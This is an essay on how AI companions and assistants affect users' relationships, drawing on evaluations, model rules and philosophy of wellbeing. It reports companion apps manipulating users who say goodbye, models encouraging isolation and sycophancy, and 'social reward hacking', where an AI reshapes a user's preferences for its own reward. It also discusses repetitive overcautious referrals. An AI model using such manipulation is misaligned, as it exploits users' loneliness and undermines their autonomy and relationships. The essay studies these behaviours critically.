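If a man tells ChatGPT that he would rather talk to it than to his brother, one psychologist might want it to encourage him to call his brother straight away, while another might want it to ask first what happened between them.

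OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, reports that Astra handled difficult cases involving under-18s better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Emotional reliance was one of six categories that improved, though the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships. OpenAI warns that results on these cases don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

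A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed mental health tests in which simulated users behave adversarially. Unlike a fixed set of messages, a simulated user can respond to what the model has just written. But the PRISM-X study found that simulated users can react differently from real people.

### A test of how chatbots describe themselves

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) compared models from several companies. From 53 detailed accounts of AI companionship on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, they identified recurring themes, such as naming the AI, grieving with its help or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages on each theme, 368 in all. One message tells the chatbot that it is always there to talk, "even at 2am".

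Each of four models replied once to every message. A fifth, Qwen-3, graded the replies against ten labels, rating each label's relevance as low, medium or high. Four of the labels describe replies that encourage companionship:

| Label | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Affirms the user's view even against accepted norms |
| Anthropomorphism | Gives the chatbot human qualities |
| Retention | Tries to keep the user talking after answering them |
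| Isolation | Presents the chatbot as better than human company |

Four other labels cover replies that set boundaries, for example by suggesting that the user talk to a person or by declining to take on a human role. The last two cover replies that only answer the question and replies that miss the point.

All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did this the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Isolation was the rarest of the four companionship-encouraging traits in every model, and the grader usually rated it low or medium. It appeared most often when users described a close relationship with the AI or revealed that they were vulnerable, which is also when it could do the most harm.

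No model was best at everything. When users wrote about love or friendship with the AI, Claude was the most likely to direct them towards other people. When they wrote about loneliness, grief or other difficulties, Claude and Gemma set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable, but that describes Claude better than o3-mini. A reply without boundaries isn't necessarily bad, since someone who writes that their cat has died may not need to be told that they are talking to software.

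The low rate of isolation is encouraging, but the label is narrow. It covers a chatbot that claims to be better company than people, but not one that calls the user's boyfriend selfish. The messages are mostly about the user's feelings for the AI, so other people seldom come up. A single reply also can't show how a model behaves after weeks of such conversations. All four models are now more than a year old.

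### When users try to leave

Companion apps have done worse on a simpler test of how they reply when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports on 200 conversations with each of six apps, in which GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o wrote something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found no manipulative replies on the sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

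Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps say goodbye about as often, between 4% and 9% of their conversations would end in a manipulative reply. The rate would be higher in long conversations, because people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 Americans talk to a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six answers. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, attributed to an invented app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

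| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
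| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did, and enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint worked by making people curious, and the others worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of conversations where people wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. One person whose chatbot had just "grabbed" them suggested talking again after eight that evening.

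The neutral farewell wished people a peaceful day, which gave them little to respond to. A friendly "Doing anything nice?" might also have kept them talking for a minute, so some of the difference may come from whether the reply invited an answer. Even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. That time could add up for someone who says goodbye every night, but the study covered only one conversation per person.

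The hint kept people longest and was no more likely than the neutral farewell to make them want to quit. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the hint.

We can't tell from the audit why the apps behave this way. Users create many of Character.AI's characters, so a jealous reply may come from how someone wrote the character. Chai had the lowest rate of the five manipulative apps, although its developers had described selecting replies to make conversations longer. If that selection inevitably produced clingy goodbyes, we would expect Chai's rate to be among the highest.

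### Companion apps compared with general assistants

Nobody has yet given companion apps and general assistants the same test. De Freitas and colleagues audited only companion apps, Kaffee and colleagues tested only general models, and Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated their own products. The evidence suggests that companion apps more often openly try to hold on to their users, while the better-documented problem in general assistants is siding with the user against someone else. The difference may be narrowing, because general models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

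Companion apps also differ from one another. The share of goodbyes that were manipulative ranged from none on Flourish to 59% on PolyBuzz, so it is hard to predict how a product will behave just from knowing that it is a companion app. The number of users matters too. Far more people in the UK use general-purpose AI than purpose-built companions, so a fault in one ChatGPT conversation in 500 could affect more people than a fault in a third of the goodbyes on a small app.

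### From the reply to the friendship

All these tests grade what a chatbot writes, and none tracks what happens to the user afterwards. A chatbot gains marks for suggesting that a woman call her sister and loses them for calling her boyfriend selfish, whether or not either remark has any effect on her. A chatbot that is fair to her boyfriend and patient with her every evening could pass every test while she gradually stops confiding in him.

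In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned having turned to other sources of support, including friends, family, professionals and digital sources. The transcripts don't show whom the rest would have asked without Claude, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance to find out what they did with it.

People's own accounts suggest that the tests may also focus on the wrong behaviour. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from seven Reddit communities. It linked AI romantic partners to strong attachment, but more often linked AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) to disruption of people's offline relationships and personal goals. An AI coach that never claims to love anyone could do well on INTIMA and let users leave without objecting, yet still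 disrupt their relationships or goals. However, the researchers inferred the disruption from what people chose to post, and someone who goes to an AI for coaching may already have had problems in a relationship or at work.

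## Whose interests an AI companion should serve

A woman in a Facebook group for Replika users wrote that she was married and had several human friends, but that her Replika was her best friend. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, cite her as evidence that friendships with AI can feel real. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated.

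Suppose she means it, and a friend invites her to dinner on an evening when she would rather stay in and talk to Replika. She asks Replika what to do. Which reply would serve her best depends on what wellbeing consists of, and philosophers have disagreed about that since Plato.

### Four accounts of what is good for her

On the simplest account, her life goes better when she gets what she wants now, so Replika should keep her company. Approval training has a similar aim. The forum post *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* says that models trained this way do what people want in the same way that people want to "doomscroll for hours".

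Adding up all the desires a user satisfies over her life is not much help in judging whether an AI companion serves her interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a drug, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that is free and unlimited and gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy thousands of desires, yet nobody has a good reason to start. An app that made the user miss it every evening, then ended the feeling when she logged on, would also do well by this count. This is a practical worry, because some participants in the steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less.

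On a more demanding account, her interests depend on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. She might still choose Replika after learning how it works and how its maker earns money. But facts may not be enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery, who turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what either life would be like. A teenager who has never had a close friend is in much the same position. The married woman knows what friends are like, but nobody knows what ten years with an AI companion does to people. This account also counts only desires she actually has. If full information would make her want to go to dinner, Replika could serve her by informing her, but not by pushing her to go while she still didn't want to.

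Hedonists think that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. On their view, it makes no difference in itself whether anyone cares about her, and the answer to the question about dinner depends on predictions, such as whether she would enjoy the evening more than she expects, or be miserable in five years if Replika closed and her friends had stopped calling. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and believed they were real. Many people would refuse to use it, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. One important difference between Replika and the machine is that Replika's user can know she is talking to software.

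Other philosophers list things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If Replika isn't a friend, an evening with it could give her comfort but not friendship, while dinner could give her both. Critics find such lists elitist. A compromise view is that friendship benefits people only when they also want or enjoy it, so a dinner she spent wishing she were at home would do her little good.

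These accounts differ most over a well-informed user who is happy with Replika and doesn't want friends. Only the list account implies that this person is missing something. But the married woman has friends and presumably likes them, so Replika could reasonably ask whether she might enjoy dinner more than she expects. That would be a good reply on every account except the simplest.

### When the companion shapes what she wants

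A companion can also change what its user wants and enjoys. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form their idea of themselves partly from how others respond to them. If others laugh at your jokes, you may conclude that you are funny. Someone whose companion laughs at every joke may come to be disappointed when her friends don't.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a blogger who did not intend to fall in love with an AI but came to enjoy talking to it more than to "99% of people". The paper argues that developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and ask only whether the AI meets them. Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI to people's goals while accounting for how the user and the AI influence each other. One possible failure is what the paper calls social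 reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that raise its short-term reward at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why it can pay. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. He scores the first one at −100. By then it has converted him, and he scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the total after n conspiracy theories is:

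−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

A system that maximises Bob's score over one step leaves him alone, but one that maximises it over three or more steps does best by converting him. A companion could similarly convert a user to the idea that her friends don't understand her. She might hate the suggestion in the first week but be grateful for it by the end of the month.

One option is to go by what she wanted before she started using the companion. This removes the companion's direct reward for changing her mind, but it can also hold her to a view she would have outgrown. Carroll and his co-authors describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might have come to question without it. A man who downloads Replika in the month after his divorce and tells it he has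 finished with people may not want it to go by that for ever.

Asking her a year later has the opposite problem. A companion could succeed by changing her until she approved of the change, and Carroll's team warn that this gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. They think standard RLHF has a similar weakness, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Later approval is sometimes well founded. A shy man who rehearses conversations with an AI and ends up enjoying parties has good reason to be glad, though his gratitude alone doesn't distinguish him from Bob.

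She could instead give her considered judgement after some time away from the companion, perhaps two weeks. It would not be replying to her as she answered, although its earlier replies might have a lasting influence on her. She might also miss it badly. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. Someone would still have to decide which of her judgements counted as considered, which is partly a moral decision.

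The most cautious of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared allows a system to act only if every version of the user, before and after any influence, would be at least as satisfied with the outcome as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. They found that each rule either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

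They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help each other without having solved this problem. A woman who talks a shy friend into going to a party may change what he wants for years, and we don't normally object. She tells him what she is trying to do, he can say no, and she earns nothing if he agrees. An AI company could meet the first two conditions fairly easily. If a user approved of her companion at the start, approves of it now and still approves after two weeks without it, overruling her would require a very good reason.

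### Her choice and the company's influence

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT should be warm without seeking emotional bonds. Some readers were angry. One, who signed as Starling, replied, "We're adults with agency who understand nuance." Another told OpenAI it had no right to meddle in relationships, "real or imagined".

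There is a good case against paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Adults can choose their own company, and they don't have to justify reading a novel instead of seeing their neighbours. A theory of wellbeing doesn't give anyone the right to interfere either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can believe certain things are good for everybody and still oppose all paternalism.

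Some users have nobody else. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) quotes John Tattersal, who says that most of his family have died, his friends have moved on, and his Replika, Violet, makes him happy. Without Violet, he may be alone. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mainly about risks, accepts that companions may particularly help people whose disabilities make social life difficult. Human company can also be worse than none. For example, a woman whose husband sneers at her opinions may think more clearly when she talks to Replika.

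People who disapprove of others' intimate lives have a poor record. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and sixteen US states still banned interracial marriage in 1967. Many supporters of these policies believed they were protecting people. That record is a good reason not to treat someone as ill for loving an AI, but it doesn't show that the relationship is like an interracial marriage, in which each person could love the other and neither was a company's product.

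Lott and Hasselberger think that the lack of mutual care is decisive. Friends want each other to flourish for the other's sake, and a chatbot doesn't care about Tattersal in that way. They add that he can't be a friend to Violet either, because software has no good of its own that he could care about. A repair may make it more useful to him, but it doesn't make its life go better. (Their argument concerns present systems. If an AI did have wellbeing, its own interests would need weighing as well.)

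Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that trying to exercise the capacity for friendship with something that can't be a friend is bad in itself. Helton compares this to practising a pseudo-science to gain knowledge it can't provide, but accepts that relief from loneliness might outweigh this badness.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Luke Roelofs replied that a man who deliberately ties his own legs together suffers no wrong when he can't walk. If a user knows that Replika isn't a friend and talks to it for comfort, she gets what she wanted. Helton argues that she may still feel cared for even though she knows better. But if she wanted that feeling, it seems a weak reason to call the relationship bad for her. Sahandi and Banks found that users could be deeply attached to an AI without attributing a mind to it, so the users Roelofs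 describes do exist. Helton's argument is stronger for users who believe that the companion loves them.

Munn and Weijers reject the demanding definition of friendship. They require only that most of the interactions are rewarding and that each side has positive intentions towards the other. Their definition includes children's friendships and friendships between people who have severe intellectual disabilities and people who don't. They think an AI could have the right intentions without any feelings, if its developers programmed it to aim at the user's good. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, is more reluctant to use the word "friend" but takes a similar view of the benefits in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. Tiberius thinks a chatbot can't be an ideal friend, but that many human friendships aren't ideal either and can still be enjoyable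 and useful. Tiberius would still regard a world where chatbots replaced human relationships as a dystopia.

Even the generous definition excludes a con artist who befriends someone in order to exploit them, however guilty he feels. So whether a companion counts as a friend depends on what its company has trained it to do. If the company selects replies to keep a user subscribing, the companion fails Munn and Weijers's test as well as Lott and Hasselberger's. Weijers (2025) observes in *Captive friends* that most companions also can't end the relationship. A friend's support through a bad year means something partly because she could have left.

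Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive on a companion that is always there and never criticises: "how can you not fall in love with that?" *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) accuses companion companies of exploiting loneliness, and the philosopher Evan Arnet criticises them for relying on it to create demand. Relying on a problem for demand isn't wrong in itself, since dentists do the same with toothache. It would be wrong to prolong the loneliness, and companies that earn money from engagement have some incentive to do so.

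Loneliness can also distort the choice to use an AI companion, as hunger can make someone accept a bad deal. A man whose friends have let him down may stop wanting friends because wanting them hurts. But people marry, emigrate and change jobs when they are lonely, and we don't overrule those decisions. Loneliness is a better reason to make a companion easy to leave, and to ask users later whether they still want it, than to deny them one.

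Respect for a user's choice protects her much better than it protects the company. If a company has trained a companion in ways that make her prefer it to her friends, people who defend her freedom have as much reason to object as people who think AI friendship is worthless.

### What she owes the friend who invited her

If the woman stops accepting invitations, her friend loses her company, and perhaps the person he would have rung when his father died. That is a real loss, but she hasn't necessarily wronged him. People see less of their friends when they have a baby, start a new job or join a choir, and their friends can't demand those evenings back. If Replika pressed her to go to dinner purely for his sake, it would be acting as if he had a claim on her time.

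Some people do have such a claim. Her husband can hold her to promises she made him, a child needs her attention, and a housebound mother may depend on her for shopping. She still has these duties even if she would rather talk to someone else or to an AI.

Her friend also has a claim to fair treatment. If Replika told her, based on one cancelled evening, that he had never cared about her, he would have the same complaint against it as against a person who spread that story. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers also train models to observe limits on harming others. Such a limit could protect him from unfairness without giving him a claim to her time.

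The effects could also add up across many users. Jang worries that leaving more listening and comforting to endlessly patient systems may change what people expect of each other. If half a choir's members stayed home with their AI companions, the choir might fold and the remaining members would lose it, though no one absent member would have wronged them. That may justify a town's support for its choir, but it is a poor reason for Replika to give one woman different advice.

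### Whether a company should owe its users loyalty

When a user asks Replika what to do with her evening, the company's interest in keeping her at home should carry no weight in the advice. The company can charge her for the service, but its revenue is irrelevant to her question. Lawyers and doctors face similar conflicts of interest, because they have knowledge and power that the people they serve lack, and they could profit from misusing that advantage. Under a duty of loyalty, the law and professional rules therefore require them to put the interests of the people they serve before their own.

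This duty doesn't have to be paternalistic. A lawyer should tell a client when her case is weak, even if she doesn't want to hear it, but the client still decides whether to settle. A companion that owed its user the same loyalty could tell her that it thinks she should go to dinner, and then accept her decision to stay in. It could not respond to her goodbye by hinting that it had more to tell her, if the company had chosen that reply to lengthen her session. That would put the company's interests ahead of hers, whichever theory of wellbeing is right.

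But lawyers are a poor model for advice about relationships. A lawyer takes the client's side because the other party can have a lawyer too, and a judge hears both. When the woman complains to Replika about her husband, nobody in the conversation speaks for him. Doctors are a better model in this respect, since treating a patient doesn't usually mean opposing someone else. Medical ethics, however, forbids doctors from having romantic relationships with current patients, partly because a patient's dependence makes it hard to choose freely. Companion apps sell romantic relationships, so applying the whole medical model would rule these out, even for people who knowingly want them. It seems better to borrow only the rule against putting the company's interests first and let adults decide what relationships they want.

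Even a company perfectly loyal to a user would have to decide whether to serve what she wants tonight or what she wanted last week. Anderson's team suggest letting users opt into a mode that serves their long-term wellbeing and choose a role for the AI: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The AI would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it. A user who chose the coach on Sunday would be allowing it to argue for going out to dinner on Thursday, but she could still stay in.

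Anderson and colleagues admit that this wouldn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people. Companies can use them for profit too. A company that wanted her to stay in could make the concierge the default and put the coach three menus down.

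## How an assistant should treat the user's friends, family and partner

Many people never change a chatbot's settings, so its default behaviour largely determines what it tells them about their friends. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for this default behaviour.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. It says that relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. People should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does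 them good and not because they feel compelled to.

Askell and colleagues describe flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive. They also call moralising and paternalism disrespectful. An assistant can easily avoid one fault by committing the other. If Claude brought up a man's friends every time he mentioned his day, it wouldn't be isolating him, but he would soon feel lectured.

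OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to the October 2025 version. It forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The model may not flirt or become unduly familiar on its own initiative, and it should help users make their own decisions about their relationships instead of deciding for them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, changing the rules for teenagers both times. Those rules are stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out talking to under-18s in romantic terms, suggesting to them that ChatGPT is conscious or has feelings, and encouraging them to depend on it emotionally.

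OpenAI and Anthropic differ over who can change the rules. OpenAI put "Respect real-world ties" at what it calls root level, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor the developers of other apps can override root-level rules. Anthropic allows more exceptions. A business that builds a companionship app on Claude can have it take on a relationship persona, within the bounds of honesty. A user who only wants to vent can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk.

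In practice the difference may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's rule doesn't forbid companionship. In one of its examples, a user who is developing romantic feelings for the chatbot asks whether that is okay. The approved reply is yes, as long as the feelings don't affect the user's real-life relationships or lead them to withdraw from what matters. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

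### When to bring up other people

An assistant could follow one of three simple policies. It could raise a user's relationships only when asked, always point the user towards other people, or do so only when it sees signs of harm.

An assistant that never brings up the user's relationships won't give anyone unwanted advice about them, and a man who asks how to make soup will just get a recipe. But people seldom say they are withdrawing from their friends, and they may not have noticed. Silence isn't neutral either, because talking to a chatbot may itself affect how much people confide in each other.

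Always referring users to other people is easy to train and test, and it would look good in court. But people learn to skip a sentence that appears every time. Jang similarly says in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that a chatbot's reminders that it is "just" a language model get old and distracting. Askell and colleagues also worry that training Claude on even a narrow rule can change its broader character. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

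Both companies lean towards having their assistants act on signs of harm. Anthropic trains Claude to encourage people in distress to connect with those they trust and with professionals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user feels like giving up on all their friends. In the approved reply, the assistant warns that talking to nobody could leave them lonelier, and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. But when a user says only that they are "feeling a little lonely tonight", the assistant in the approved reply offers sympathy and a chat without mentioning other people.

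This seems right, since most people who feel lonely one evening don't need advice about their social lives. It also requires good judgement from the model. Common Sense Media tested Claude on the sensitive subjects that teenagers bring to it and found that it often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer them to someone else. Claude is meant for adults and may do better with them, but adults also give ambiguous hints.

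### How often a detector would be wrong

Harmful attachment is rare, so even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it, or 150 in every 100,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector spots 90% of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would flag 135 of the 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,850, which is about 1,000 people. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

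(0.0015 × 0.90) / (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12

About seven in eight alarms would be false. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

With the same assumptions, the three policies would have these results for every 100,000 users:

| Policy | Attached users reached | Attached users missed | Others reached needlessly |
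|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise relationships unasked | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Always point to other people | 150 | 0 | 99,850 |
| Act on signs of harm | 135 | 15 | about 1,000 |

The table is unfair to the policy of always pointing users to other people, because no sensible company would apply it to a question about soup. The table also treats everyone who is attached to an AI companion as needing help, though some of them may be doing well.

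Whether it is worth bothering 1,000 people to reach 135 depends on what the assistant does when the detector flags someone. If it asks, "Does your sister know how tired you are?", the people who didn't need the question lose a few seconds. If it refuses to continue talking or lectures them about real friendship, it will offend a lot of people who had only thanked it warmly. So an assistant should need much stronger evidence to take a drastic step than to ask a mild question.

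Checking only conversations about people's private lives would make the alarms more reliable. If a tenth of users had such conversations in a given week, and all 150 attached users were among them, the rate in that group would be 1.5%, and about 58% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because a lonely person is harder to tell apart from someone having a bad week than from someone asking for a recipe.

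An assistant can also take an interest in people the user has already mentioned, which requires no detector. If a user said at the start that she was staying with her sister, the assistant can later ask what her sister thinks. This is an ordinary question that reminds the user she has someone nearby to talk to, without implying that anything is wrong with her.

### Someone who prefers the AI to people

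OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AIs "more than real people". In it, ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says that people can surprise and challenge the user and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen, and that the user deserves connection with others too. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

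Askell and colleagues say that because many people send Claude similar messages, its reply to any one of them is more like a policy than an individual choice. They suggest that Claude can judge a reply by imagining the message coming from 1,000 different users. Of 1,000 people who say they prefer AI to people, some will be joking after a helpful chat about tax. One may have a stammer, another may have flatmates who mock him, and a few may not have spoken to anyone for weeks.

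The question at the end of OpenAI's sample reply suits all of these users, and ChatGPT could tell from the answer which of them it was talking to. The reply's praise of human company suits fewer of them, since the man with the cruel flatmates, for example, has just had a day of unwelcome surprises and challenges from real people. ChatGPT would do better to ask its question first and then decide whether he needs encouragement, practical help or nothing.

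Pointing people elsewhere can also feel like rejection. People ask "Have you tried talking to someone about this?" when they want a conversation to end. A woman who believes she wears her friends out may conclude that she has worn out the chatbot too. One reader of Jang's post found the idea that they were talking to a tool "personally insulting". One comment isn't enough to tell how common that reaction is, but someone who feels insulted is unlikely to take advice about their friends.

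Under OpenAI's rules for conversations about mental health, the model should never change the subject or leave the conversation. One of OpenAI's examples of a bad reply to a suicidal user begins by saying that the assistant is not a therapist and encouraging the user to find one. The approved reply also suggests talking to a friend, a relative or a counsellor and gives crisis lines, but it first responds to what the user said about letting everyone down. This order helps the user see that the suggestion isn't a way of getting rid of them.

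It is much harder to say whether such suggestions lead to more contact with people. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, but that estimate doesn't cover what users did afterwards. The experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn comes closer to answering the question, since people who had used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Helping a man work out what to say to his brother may therefore do more good than telling him that brothers are important, although the experiment didn't compare the two.

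### Quarrels and abuse

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is no longer sure they like a man asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply says that only the user can decide, and asks when things started to change. The rejected one says yes immediately and tells the user to move on to "bigger and better things".

The approved reply works because the user is asking about their own feelings. In a quarrel, people usually want to know whether someone else has behaved badly, and "only you can decide" would dodge the question. An assistant can tell the woman whose boyfriend went through her phone that doing so without asking is a breach of trust. It can add that it doesn't know why he did it, ask what he said when she raised it, and help her tell him how she felt. That way, it judges what he did, as she described it, without declaring him a controlling person.

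An assistant can be fair to a user's partner without being neutral about everything. If he has admitted to lying about an affair, the assistant needn't treat his honesty as a matter of perspective. Askell and colleagues use the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy.

Now suppose he goes through her phone every night, has stopped her seeing her sister and last week held her by the throat. An assistant that treated every relationship as worth saving would be dangerous here. It should protect her relationship with her sister, since abusive partners often cut people off from anyone who might help them. It should also tell her plainly that this is abuse, ask whether she is safe now and direct her to a domestic violence service. Askell and colleagues say that when someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default give basic safety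 information or refer the person to emergency services, whatever the business running the app has told it.

The assistant has still heard only one side, but wrongly doubting her would be far worse than wrongly believing her. She could die if she is telling the truth and it doubts her, whereas believing an exaggerated account would put her partner under unfair suspicion in a private conversation. Even so, it shouldn't simply tell her to walk out tonight, because leaving can be the most dangerous time. A specialist can help her plan where to go and how to stop him reading her messages.

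When a user says her partner is abusing her, the assistant can help keep her safe without helping with everything she wants to do against him. If she asks for help getting into his email or tracking his car, the assistant has heard only her side, and abusers also describe themselves as victims. It can refuse those requests and still help her find somewhere to stay.

### Someone who can't leave the house

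Suggesting that a woman meet a friend for coffee is useless if her illness keeps her at home. An assistant should start from what she can do. It could help her write to a former colleague, find a telephone befriending service or arrange video calls for the time of day when she has the most energy. The man in the Amazon Echo study who saw his niece on her combine harvester already wanted to see her, but he needed a screen and someone to call.

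The assistant should also be willing to just talk to her, since this would displace little other company. If she asks it to stop suggesting therapists, Anthropic's rules let her turn off those suggestions when there are no signs of risk. The rules' only example is professional help, but it would be odd if she couldn't also turn off other suggestions, such as joining a book club.

### Writing to friends on the user's behalf

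An assistant that can send messages affects friendships directly. If a man asks it to help him word a letter of condolence, then edits and sends the letter himself, he is doing something much like choosing a card. But suppose he tells it to answer all the texts from a friend who is getting divorced. After a month, the friend thinks he has been confiding in someone who knows him, but the man has no idea that his friend isn't sleeping. A company the friend never chose to deal with has also received an account of his marriage.

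OpenAI's rules don't clearly prevent this. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, its models should not mislead third parties by default, but a user can override that rule with an explicit instruction. Anthropic's standard is stricter in one respect, because Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". But that standard covers only Claude's own sincere statements. Claude's rules about harm determine whether it should help a user write to a friend about an invented headache. If Claude sends the texts itself under the user's name, it's unclear whether they are the user's statements or Claude's.

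A better test is whether the friend knows whom he is talking to. If the man approves each message, the friend is right to think he is hearing from the man, but if nobody reviews the messages before they are sent, the friend should know that an AI is replying. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be honest and considerate towards people on the other side of a negotiation without representing their interests, and that is a reasonable standard here too. The assistant must not deceive the friend about how much time the man is giving him, but it doesn't have to argue that the man owes him more.

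OpenAI's principles for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) add two more safeguards. The agent should act only within the scope the user has agreed to, and it should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. If a man asks it to clear his Thursday for work, it should check with him before cancelling dinner with his mother, because he can rebook the restaurant but can't take back a message she has read.

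An agent might also contact someone when the user seems to be at risk. In limited, high-risk situations, OpenAI sends safety notifications to parents who have linked accounts with their teenagers. For adults, the Model Spec tells models to avoid sharing private information without explicit authorisation. That is the right default while detectors are unreliable. With the detector described above, seven of every eight messages to a user's sister would only reveal that the user had been confiding in a chatbot. An adult who wants this protection could choose in advance whom the assistant may contact and in what circumstances.

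### Where the accounts of wellbeing agree, and where they part

Philosophers disagree about why friends are good for people, but how an assistant should treat a user's friends mostly doesn't depend on the answer. If an assistant turns a woman against a friend on weak evidence, she could lose years of enjoyment. She would also be acting on a belief she might reject if she knew more, and damaging a friendship that may be good for her in itself. Only the view that her life goes best when she gets what she wants now could favour doing this, and only if she would rather hear agreement than the truth. All the views support helping her ring her sister when she wants to. They give the assistant no good reason to try to keep her talking when she says goodbye, because she wants to go, and enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

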